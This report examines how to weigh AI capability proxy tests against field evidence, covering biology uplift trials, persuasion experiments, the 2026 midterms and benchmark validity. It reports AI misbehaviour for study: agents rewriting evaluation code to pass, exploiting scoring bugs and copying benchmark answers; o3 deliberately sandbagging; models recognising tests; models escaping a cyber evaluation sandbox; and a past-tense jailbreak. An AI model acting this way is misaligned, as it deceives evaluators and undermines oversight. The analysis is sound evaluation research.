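# Weighing positive proxy tests against negative field evidence of AI capabilities

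## What proxy tests and field evidence are, and how they come to disagree

Before an AI model is released, developers and governments want to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a company's network or automate skilled technical work. Evaluators usually can't test these abilities directly, so they set a safer task that resembles the real one and infer the dangerous ability from the result. This is a proxy test, and the real-world ability it is meant to measure is the target capability. Field evidence comes from real use, or from trials in similar conditions.

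Proxy tests and field evidence can disagree. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 novices working in a laboratory over eight weeks. The half with access to leading models, including o3, did not perform significantly better than the half with only the internet.

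Which result one believes matters because developers use such results to decide how strictly to safeguard a model. Several have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access). According to Bengio and colleagues, testing had not definitively shown that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but Anthropic could not rule it out and released the model under stricter safeguards in 2025. OpenAI took the same precaution with two of its models that year, also without definitive evidence. These decisions rested largely on proxy tests, so a later trial that finds nothing raises the question of whether to reverse them.

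### Why evaluators use stand-ins

The most direct experiment would be to give volunteers a chatbot and ask them to make a weapon, which would be unethical. Even studying AI assistance in weapons development, or publishing the findings, risks violating national security laws or the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, according to Bengio and colleagues. The findings may also be an information hazard, meaning knowledge that can do harm if shared.

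Realistic tests can also be dangerous in cyber security. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a post from a Washington think tank, argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or real crises, and that they should not do so after recent containment failures. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

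Trials are also expensive, and slow compared with the pace of model releases. The laboratory trial took 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Two newer models came out during that time, and Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Expert judgement is also scarce. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological (CB) risk from a Claude Mythos model, says that some evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. It also warns that slow tests with subjective grading may become impractical as models improve faster. A set of questions with automatic marking avoids these problems, and an evaluator can run it again on each new model.

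### The main kinds of proxy test

Question sets are the simplest proxy tests. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes closed-ended tasks, where the model picks from given options, from open-ended ones, where it has to produce something new. The difference matters because a model can sometimes reach the right option by a shortcut. Even a good question set covers a limited part of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the usual biology sets measure factual knowledge and short tasks in tidy digital settings.

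Scores on any such test also depend on elicitation, the effort spent on prompts, tools and training to get a model's best performance. Carro and colleagues include the prompt, the auxiliary tools and the budget of text or queries among the things an evaluator has to specify. A model that fails a task from a bare prompt may pass with a search tool and a larger budget. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and it is hard to show with much confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous.

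Simulated environments require the model to act. The standard version for cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player looks for hidden information or gets past security defences in a system set up for the purpose. Other evaluators build mock offices and give the model work there. Unlike a list of questions, a simulation can test whether a model carries a plan through several steps, but the designer still decides how messy the simulated world is.

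Some proxy tests involve physical laboratory work with harmless materials, in the hope that the skills carry over to harmful ones. Bengio and colleagues call these "benign proxy tasks" and give culturing low-risk bacteria and synthesising pharmaceuticals as examples. The novices in the 2025 trial worked with an adeno-associated virus carrying the gene for a green fluorescent protein. Glowing cells were an intermediate milestone; to succeed, a participant had to produce at least 20 billion copies of the viral genome per millilitre.

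Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other tools they would have, usually by giving the model to one group, withholding it from another and comparing the results. Many of these studies involve no hands-on work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes one from March 2026, a collaboration among Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, which compared novices using several leading models with novices using ordinary internet search on biosecurity knowledge tasks. In another, which CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. The study did not test whether any of them could have followed the protocol.

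*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* lists uplift trials as one of three main methods for evaluating misuse, along with automated assessments and expert red-teaming. In red-teaming, specialists play the adversary and try to get dangerous help from the model. Unlike a fixed set of questions, they can adapt to what the model does, but the findings vary with who is on the team and what tools the model has.

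One field of work can also serve as a proxy for others. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report focused on whether the company's models could automate AI research, the field its staff understand best. It treated this as an early proxy for automating research and development more widely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment by an organisation that tests AI models, describes that choice. The tasks in a proxy of this kind can be real work in the field.

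### The kinds of field evidence

A realistic trial is a controlled experiment in which people or systems do the actual kind of work, such as laboratory procedures or paid programming. It works like a drug trial, with access to the AI system as the treatment and a control group to show what would have happened without it.

The deployment record is everything people observe after a model's release, and it comes in several forms. Usage logs hold what people asked and what the model answered. In one medical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Incident records collect cases of harm or misuse. For instance, AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Economic outcomes are the least direct form.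 If models could replace whole occupations, employment figures should eventually reflect it. The *International AI Safety Report* gives early evidence of no change in overall employment, but some fall in demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

Unlike any trial, logs and incident records capture real users, motives and obstacles, but they lack a control group. If an attacker used a chatbot and succeeded, the log alone doesn't show whether he would have succeeded without it.

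"Proxy" and "field" are relative labels. The laboratory trial is field evidence compared with a virology question set, because participants had to keep cells alive themselves, but it is a proxy compared with an actual attempt to make a weapon. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. They split the work into separate tasks that no participant had to combine into one project, and they simplified some of those tasks. They also banned study outside the sessions, a limit that a real attacker would not follow. Some of these choices made the work easier than a real attempt, while the study ban made it harder, so the trial does not clearly overstate or understate the danger.

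The same difficulty arises with the distinction Carro and colleagues draw between capability evaluations and "real-world impact evaluations", which measure a system's effects after deployment and typically involve human subjects. The laboratory trial fits neither category comfortably, because it had human subjects and a control group but took place in a setting that the experimenters had arranged entirely. It seems better to ask which step between the test and the harm a result skips than to argue over what to call it.

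### Three things that people call negative

The claim that there is no evidence of real-world uplift may mean any of three things, and how much weight it deserves depends a good deal on which one is meant.

The writer may mean a null result, meaning that a comparison found no statistically significant effect. How informative a null result is depends on the study's statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. In the laboratory trial, 5 of the 76 people with only the internet (about 7%) completed the core sequence of tasks. If the models had doubled the odds of completion, the rate would have risen to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a gain of that size, and a 73% chance if the odds had tripled. A null result from such a study is a real measurement, but it does not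 rule out effects that a safety official would care about.

Or the writer may mean a silent record, a deployment record in which nobody has noticed a case of the harm or ability. METR judged that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could not carry out research and development in key domains, based on its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of the model automating any of them. Relying on the lack of reports is reasonable there, because a company that had automated a field of research would often have reason to announce it. The same argument is weaker for poisoning, because people planning one have every reason to keep quiet.

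Safeguards also make an absence of reported harm harder to interpret. A model on the market may refuse dangerous requests, and its developer may monitor for misuse and close accounts. If no harm follows, either the model lacked the ability or the safeguards worked, and the record alone is not enough to tell which. The laboratory trial avoided this problem because its models ran without safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content. It therefore measured ability more directly, but its results are a less accurate guide to what a member of the public could get from the models.

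The third possibility is that nobody has looked, or that those who looked won't share what they found. Data on how states use AI for weapons is often classified. Developers withhold some evaluation results because they are sensitive, and chemical risks have been tested less than biological ones. In these cases there is no negative finding, so the lack of evidence should not change anyone's opinion in either direction, although people easily mistake it for reassurance.

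### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". They trace the gap to three weaknesses.

Many tests lack construct validity, meaning they do not measure the ability they claim to measure. One cause is a multiple-choice format that lets a model find answers through shortcuts. Another is contamination, where the test questions appeared in the model's training data and it can recite the answers.

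A test can also measure something real and still have low predictive validity, the degree to which scores predict results outside the test. In one study that Bengio and colleagues report, researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions, so the scores alone would not have revealed the change.

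The last weakness is that no test plan can cover every use of a general-purpose system or every wording of a request. Even small changes in wording can matter. For example, researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Proxy tests can understate a model's abilities as well as overstate them, so their disagreement with field evidence is not a reason to discount every alarming score. The capabilities chapter of the *International AI Safety Report* describes tests as often overstating practical usefulness. But models have increasingly come to distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability under evaluation, a pattern known as sandbagging. Dangerous abilities could then go undetected before release. For biology and chemistry in particular, Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether the evaluations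 understate or overstate the risk. They also warn that when red-teaming identifies no risks, this does not imply that the risks are low.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a result should count, whichever way it points. It is the probability of the result if the capability is present, divided by its probability if the capability is absent. Suppose 90% of models able to help a novice would pass a question set, and 60% of models unable to help would also pass. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 4 that the model could help (a probability of 20%) should move to odds of 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. If only 10% of the unable models would pass, the ratio is 9 and the probability rises to about 69%. The model's score is the same in both cases, so a developer who publishes only the score leaves out the number that explains the difference, which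 is how often models without the ability would pass.

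## First step: state which claim the evidence is meant to settle

People who disagree about whether an AI system is dangerous are often using the same words to make different claims. "The model can help with cyber attacks" may be a capability claim, meaning that the model completes an attack when a skilled evaluator sets it up well. It may be an uplift claim, meaning that a particular kind of person, such as a criminal with little training, gets further with the model than with the tools he already has. Or it may be a harm claim, meaning that there will be more or worse attacks because the model exists.

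Question sets and simulated environments mostly bear on the capability claim. Trials with a control group bear on the uplift claim, for the kind of person who took part. The deployment record bears on the harm claim, though safeguards can reduce the number of incidents it shows. Many apparent disagreements between proxy tests and field evidence come from comparing results about different claims. For instance, a trial in which novices gained little from a model does not refute a test in which the model outscored experts.

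Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend measuring capability and uplift separately in one experiment. Besides the usual groups of people with and without the model, they would test the model alone. The uplift ratio is the score of people with the model divided by the score of people without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people succeed without the model, 30% succeed with it, and the model alone succeeds 60% of the time. The uplift ratio is 3, but people with the model succeed only half as often as the model alone, perhaps because they ask the wrong questions or overrule good answers. An evaluator who tested only the model would overestimate what these people can do with it.

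The harm claim could be true without the uplift claim, and vice versa. Total harm depends on how many people try as well as how often they succeed, so a model that makes attempts take less effort could increase harm by leading more people to try, even if it doesn't improve anyone's odds. Uplift could also be large without increasing harm, if the people who want to do harm don't use the model.

### What a positive result establishes

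A model that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on capability. The bound holds only in the test's own setting, and only if the model did not recite memorised answers or exploit a marking error. If a model correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set, it should score about the same on more questions of the same kind. Real attackers face problems from outside that set, and the model might do worse or better on those.

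A null result in the field does not refute a sound positive test, because the test shows that the model succeeded under one set of conditions and the field result shows no measurable difference under another. But the field result can weaken the inference from the test to real use. Policy usually rests on that inference, so the null result may still matter a great deal.

Low scores do not set an upper bound in the same way. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory). When researchers on Project Naptime gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds at all. They seem right that evaluations cannot prove an upper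 bound, but a model that keeps failing after months of skilled effort is still less likely to have an ability than one nobody has tried hard to test.

### The persuasion experiments

Persuasion is a useful example because the experimental results are strong and a national election soon followed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. The paper came out in June, and a revised version with a follow-up survey came out in November.

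In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The partner was either a frontier model or a person, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included world championship debaters and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations before the study. The canvassers received the topics a week in advance and competed for cash prizes.

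Across the first two experiments, the models moved attitudes 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. In the first experiment, the debaters moved attitudes 6.0 points less than the models did. In the second, debaters who had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said at key moments still moved attitudes 4.1 points less. The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than the models did.

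The models' advantage seems to come from volume. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more of these claims were generally more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

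The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Other experiments tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris, on a 100-point scale, before the 2024 US election. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots shifted opposition supporters by up to 10 points. About one in 25 US respondents and one in ten in the other two countries changed how they said they would vote. David Rand, a senior author of the research, cautioned that intentions are not votes. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026),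 he said the average conversation lasted perhaps six minutes and had three to four times the effect of a standard political ad. The literature review in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also attributes the persuasion mainly to facts and evidence, and reports conflicting results on whether tailoring messages to the individual helps.

All this supports the capability claim that frontier models can change the stated attitudes of paid online participants in a text conversation of several minutes. The comparison with canvassers also supports a narrow uplift claim, that an organisation that already has someone's attention in a chat window could probably persuade them more with a model than with a hired canvasser. Neither finding measures effects on votes.

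### What to fix before comparing two results

An effect size has little meaning without the conditions that produced it. Before setting a proxy result against a field result, the reader should write down six things for each:

- The actor: who uses the model, with what skill, motive and practice. Novices and experts may gain very different amounts.
- The comparison tools: what the actor would use otherwise. The models' effect was 13.9 points against a neutral chat but much smaller against a canvasser doing the same job.
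- The model version: its date, instructions and tools, since developers can change a product without renaming it.
- Safeguards: whether they were on or off.
- The time allowed: minutes or months, and one attempt or many.
- The measure of success: a rating straight after a chat, a donation and a vote are different outcomes.

Vaccaro and colleagues add that researchers should decide on such conditions before a study starts, including any chance for users to learn through repeated practice. The items fit into one sentence, which the reader can fill in for each result:

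> [Actor], using [model, version and date] with safeguards [on/off] and given [time and attempts], achieved [measure of success] at a rate of [figure], compared with [figure] for similar actors using [comparison tools].

A blank that nobody can fill is informative too. For a deployment record it is often the last figure, the rate without AI.

### What happened in the 2026 midterms

The most visible field evidence came from the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026. Spending on AI-generated advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million, according to Wesleyan Media Project figures in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign released an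 AI video of James Talarico defacing a Bible, but Talarico won. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought the ads were not necessarily pivotal in the way traditional ads might be.

This is weak evidence about whether the ads worked. Many polls had already predicted a Democratic victory, and the results don't show how the losing candidates would have done without the ads. The results are even weaker evidence against the persuasion experiments, which tested conversations rather than ads. A video of opponents hiding in a Trojan horse, which one Republican candidate released in Michigan, cannot answer a voter's objections with a stream of factual claims.

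Foreign influence operations mostly failed at an earlier stage, before they reached voters. Graphika, which analyses social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University, told CNA that most small operations would probably not reach real voters. He also thought it was too early to say whether election safeguards had worked, partly because researchers depend on social media companies for the data.

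Ordinary chatbots come closer to the experiments, but they reached a limited part of the electorate. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults reported using one for information about the 2026 election. Users asked factual questions, such as when the election was, much more often than whom to vote for. Estimates of reach vary with survey wording, and CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives a range from 8% to 40%.

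The same post, from a Princeton technology policy centre, describes an audit of 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts in five states just before the vote. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When its memory of past conversations was switched on, its answers moved about a tenth of a standard deviation towards the user's party. That slant seems more likely to confirm people's views than to change them. In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, researchers had instructed the models to change people's minds.

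The campaign texting described in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* is probably the closest match to the experiments. Campaigns gave language models approved material and had them text voters, sometimes to change their minds. Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. But phone messages are usually short, so a texting bot may be closer to the slowed-down models in the experiments than to the full-speed ones. A count of messages sent would not show whether the bot changed voters' minds, because it gives no comparison with voters it did not text.

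### Reach and persistence

Even a very persuasive conversation has little effect on an election if few people have it or if the effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated their attitudes 5 to 10 months after the conversation, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither the models nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. Rand reported that in the earlier experiments, about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States.

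An invented example shows how reach and persistence combine. Suppose a conversation shifts support for a candidate by 10 percentage points among the people who have it. The campaign reaches 2% of voters, and 40% of the shift lasts until election day. The change across the whole electorate is:

10 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.08 percentage points

Nobody could detect a change of that size in an election result, even though the model in this example is exactly as persuasive as an experiment would suggest. The change could still matter, since 0.08% of 5 million votes is 4,000 votes, enough to decide a very close race.

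Now suppose the campaign reaches 30% of voters in the last few days and 90% of the shift lasts. The change becomes 2.7 points, which analysts might well notice, though a rival campaign with its own bot could cancel part of it. Reach may be the harder number to raise in practice. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does. The median conversation in their study also lasted 14 minutes, which is hard to reproduce when people aren't paid to take part. It is not yet known whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

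### Telling an apparent conflict from a real one

With the form filled in for both sides, the persuasion experiments and the AI ads turn out to have little in common.

| Item | Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues | AI ads, as described by CNA |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Researchers instructing a model to persuade | Political campaigns and their supporters |
| Comparison | Neutral chat, debaters, canvassers | No control group |
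| Model | Named language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 | AI tools for making or altering images and video |
| Safeguards | Models argued as instructed | Some AI and social media companies monitored election content |
| Time allowed | Typically 10 to 14 minutes of conversation | However long a viewer watched |
| Measure of success | Attitudes and donations | Election results |

A difference in any row may be enough to explain the gap between two results. If the rows match, the next step is to work out what effect the proxy result predicts in the field and whether the field evidence could have detected it. For example, a predicted change of 0.08 points does not conflict with an election in which nobody saw an effect. The two results conflict when they concern the same claim under similar conditions and the predicted effect is large enough to detect but does not appear.

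Two findings about ChatGPT from the same election season differ more sharply. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports a Yale study of about 2,500 weekly chatbot users, in which ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations after users had shared their political views. The Princeton audit's rate was 2 in 576. But the Yale participants talked with the chatbots over several turns, while the Princeton team sent fixed questions to each account. Users who explain their views at length and then ask for a match are making a different request from users who ask a single set question.

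The date also matters. The Princeton team repeated its audit a week after the election with the same set-up, except that some questions were in the past tense. According to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026), ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers. Before the election, 78% of answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information, but afterwards none did. The Yale and Princeton results therefore probably don't conflict. To check, researchers could run both kinds of conversation in the same accounts on the same days.

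For persuasion, a real conflict would need something like a randomised campaign trial. A campaign would choose at random which voters its bot contacted, then measure voters' attitudes on the same day. The bot would use the same model and instructions as the experiments, in conversations of similar length. If a trial large enough to detect a shift of several points found almost no shift, differences in reach or persistence could not explain the result. Researchers would have to ask whether paid volunteers are easier to persuade than other voters, or whether their ratings reflect a wish to please the experimenters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some of the models' effect remained months later, which is one reason to doubt the second explanation.

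## Second step: judge how well the proxy test predicts the real ability

When a proxy result and a field result concern the same claim under similar conditions and still disagree, the proxy result may be wrong. It can be a false positive, where a model passes without having the capability, or a false negative, where a model has the capability but fails. These two error rates determine the likelihood ratio, and therefore how strongly a pass supports the claim that the model has the capability.

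Construct validity is easy to confuse with predictive validity. The models that researchers tuned to sound warm showed that a test can measure something real and still predict badly. A test can also predict something it doesn't measure. Vocabulary scores might predict how well models write software because larger models are better at both, but they would stop doing so if a developer trained a model on vocabulary lists. Carro and colleagues warn against mistaking a metric for the goal it stands for, and cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A decision about safeguards depends on predictive validity, but if a test lacks construct validity, there is little reason to expect it to predict as well for the next model as it did for earlier ones.

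### Passing without the ability

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (May 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues collected examples of misleading scores in tests of AI agents, systems that plan and act over many steps with tools such as a web browser. They read hundreds of logs, the records of an agent's instructions, reasoning and actions, and checked their findings against reports from METR, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and others. They argue that a pass or fail mark doesn't show how the agent reached the result. A score may misrepresent the ability, the ability may not carry over to real use, and an agent may take harmful actions while reaching a correct result.

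The simplest way for a model to pass a test without having the ability is to find the answer. It may have memorised the answer in training, but an agent with internet access can also look it up during the test. In one cybersecurity evaluation, agents found online write-ups containing the exact strings they were supposed to uncover. In a web research test, agents came across the dataset in a public repository, noted that it was a benchmark for AI systems, and copied from it. On SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, some agents could read later versions of the code in the project's history.

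Some other agents edited the evaluation code so that it always reported success, and others exploited bugs in the scoring function. One agent was supposed to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the paper's scripts, but it read text files instead.

Kirgis and colleagues accept that such successes show some capability, possibly an important one. A real attacker would also search the web for an answer. So whether such a pass is a false positive depends on the claim being tested. Copying a write-up is no evidence that a model can break into systems whose flaws nobody has published. An agent that rewrites the marking code hasn't done the set task, but it has shown a skill that a security team would want to know about.

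Hints are harder to spot in a log, because they are part of the task. Players in a capture-the-flag exercise know that a flaw exists and what success looks like, so persistence will eventually work. A real attacker may spend a week on a system with no usable flaw and have no way of knowing it. Question sets have a similar weakness, because somebody has already worked out what to ask and phrased it clearly, which may be the hardest part for a novice.

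### The steps a test leaves out

A test with perfect marking and no leaks can still mislead if it omits the steps that are hard in reality. For dangerous abilities this is probably the most important source of error, since designers have to remove the dangerous parts, and those are often among the hard ones. If a project succeeds only when every step succeeds, its overall chance of success is a product:

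P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Each p is the chance of completing a step, given that the earlier ones went well. Take an invented cyber attack with four steps: getting a first foothold in the network (30%), writing code that exploits a flaw (40%), staying unnoticed (20%), and finding and extracting the valuable data (50%). Now suppose a model raises the second step from 40% to 90% and does nothing for the others:

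- Without the model: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.2%
- With the model: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.7%

A test of the second step alone would show a gain of 50 percentage points, while the chance of a successful attack rises by only 1.5 points. Both are increases by a factor of 2.25, so the test predicts the relative gain correctly but predicts very poorly how often attacks will succeed. A small trial would almost certainly miss the 1.5-point increase, which would still matter if thousands of people were trying.

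A test of exploit-writing alone can instead understate the uplift. If the model also doubled the chance of staying unnoticed, the whole attack would succeed 5.4% of the time, 4.5 times the original rate. But if the actor has no chance of completing one step, help with the others makes no difference. It is therefore useful to list the steps of the real task, mark those the test covers, and ask how hard each remaining step is and whether the model helps with it. Kirgis and colleagues note, for example, that pop-ups and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, can hold back web agents even as their other skills improve.

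### Failing despite the ability

Project Naptime's better tools for GPT-4 Turbo were a dramatic case of elicitation, but the log analyses contain many ordinary ones. In some agent evaluations, tool-use errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, raised performance on a cybersecurity test 10% by installing missing Python packages. Epoch AI found that improving the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, raised SWE-Bench scores by up to 20%.

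Test results also depend on the token budget. In one set of cyber evaluations, each tenfold increase in the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) raised scores by roughly the same number of points, up to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stops at one million tokens can therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the model.

Marking errors can lower scores as well as raise them. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators may also count refusals as failures. The UK AI Security Institute found that it had underestimated models' skill on a cybersecurity evaluation because safeguards led some to refuse outright and others to quietly stop working on the task.

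Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, which tests whether an agent can act as a customer service representative. The agent talks with a simulated passenger, looks up and changes bookings, and follows a written policy. Its score is usually the share of tasks it completes successfully on every one of several attempts, in this case five. The team found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average score of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

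That near-doubling is partly arithmetic. The two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the excluded tasks, so removing half the test had to nearly double the score. The search was also much more likely to find wrongly failed agents than wrongly passed ones, because the team began with tasks that nearly every agent failed and its automated reviewers looked only at failed runs. The faults themselves seem real, since a separate review by Amazon researchers flagged 24 tasks and agreed with the team's verdict on 41 of the 50. Automated log reading was less reliable, as the two language models used as judges flagged 35 and 33 tasks, many of which had no faults.

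Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but in the logs, simulated passengers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy, for instance by granting a refund. An airline that compared only their scores would have missed this difference.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also perform differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. In 2025 researchers asked nine models to sort 1,000 transcripts, half from evaluations and half from real use. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, and it scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. OpenAI found that reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, which it calls "metagaming", became more common during some of the training meant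 to improve its models' capabilities.

The main worry for dangerous-capability tests is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says in its 2026 risk report that a model might hold back because people told it to, or by its own choice, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. Some direct evidence comes from Apollo Research tests, cited by Kirgis and colleagues, in which o3 reasoned that doing too well on science questions would be penalised and deliberately answered some wrongly.

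It is much less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's results overall. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies linking recognition to more refusals and inflated safety scores. But according to the literature review in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one experiment that manipulated models' awareness found effects that varied in size and direction between models. Another added remarks about being in a test to models' written reasoning, or deleted them, and found at most small effects on their answers.

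Developers' own reports don't always settle how well a test predicts real ability. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), examines the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Researchers who read the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

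If a model can recognise that it is in a capability test, that is mainly a reason to distrust low scores, because the model may hold back. Recognising the test cannot give the model a skill it lacks, although it can inflate the score by prompting the model to recall leaked answers or play to the marking. In tests of good behaviour, recognition mainly casts doubt on reassuring scores, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being observed.

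### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which they expect to stand in for the outcome that matters. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out what a valid surrogate would have to do. If a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, it should have no effect on the true outcome, and vice versa. His central condition for this can be written as:

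P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Here Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the outcome. A correlation between surrogate and outcome is necessary but not enough, because the surrogate also has to capture all of the treatment's effect on the outcome.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die than those without them. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so many doctors expected them to save lives. The trial randomised only patients whose extra beats had already responded to a drug. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two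 drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs had reduced the extra beats but also caused fatal rhythm disturbances, which a count of extra beats did not capture.

In the AI version, Z is the model, S its test score and T its success at the real task. Prentice's condition then requires that two models with the same score do equally well at the real task. Contamination breaks it, because a model that memorised the answers and a model that worked them out can have the same score. Training on problems that closely resemble the test can also break it, by raising the score without improving the real ability, much as the drugs reduced extra beats without protecting the heart.

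The surrogate in CAST was dangerous because it was falsely reassuring. In a test for dangerous abilities, a low score is the reassuring result, so the closest counterpart to CAST is a model that fails the test but can still do the harm. A false alarm causes a different problem, because it leads to unnecessary safeguards.

Proxy tests for AI are harder to validate than surrogates in medicine. Cardiologists could settle the question by counting deaths, but nobody can run the trial that would show whether a biology test predicts success at making a weapon. A drug also stays the same for as long as doctors prescribe it, so a surrogate that researchers have checked for that drug remains useful. Developers replace their models within months and may train the next one differently, so a test that predicted one model's abilities may not predict the next one's. A model may also recognise the test and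 change its behaviour, whereas counting extra heartbeats doesn't affect how often they occur.

### Checking tests against production data

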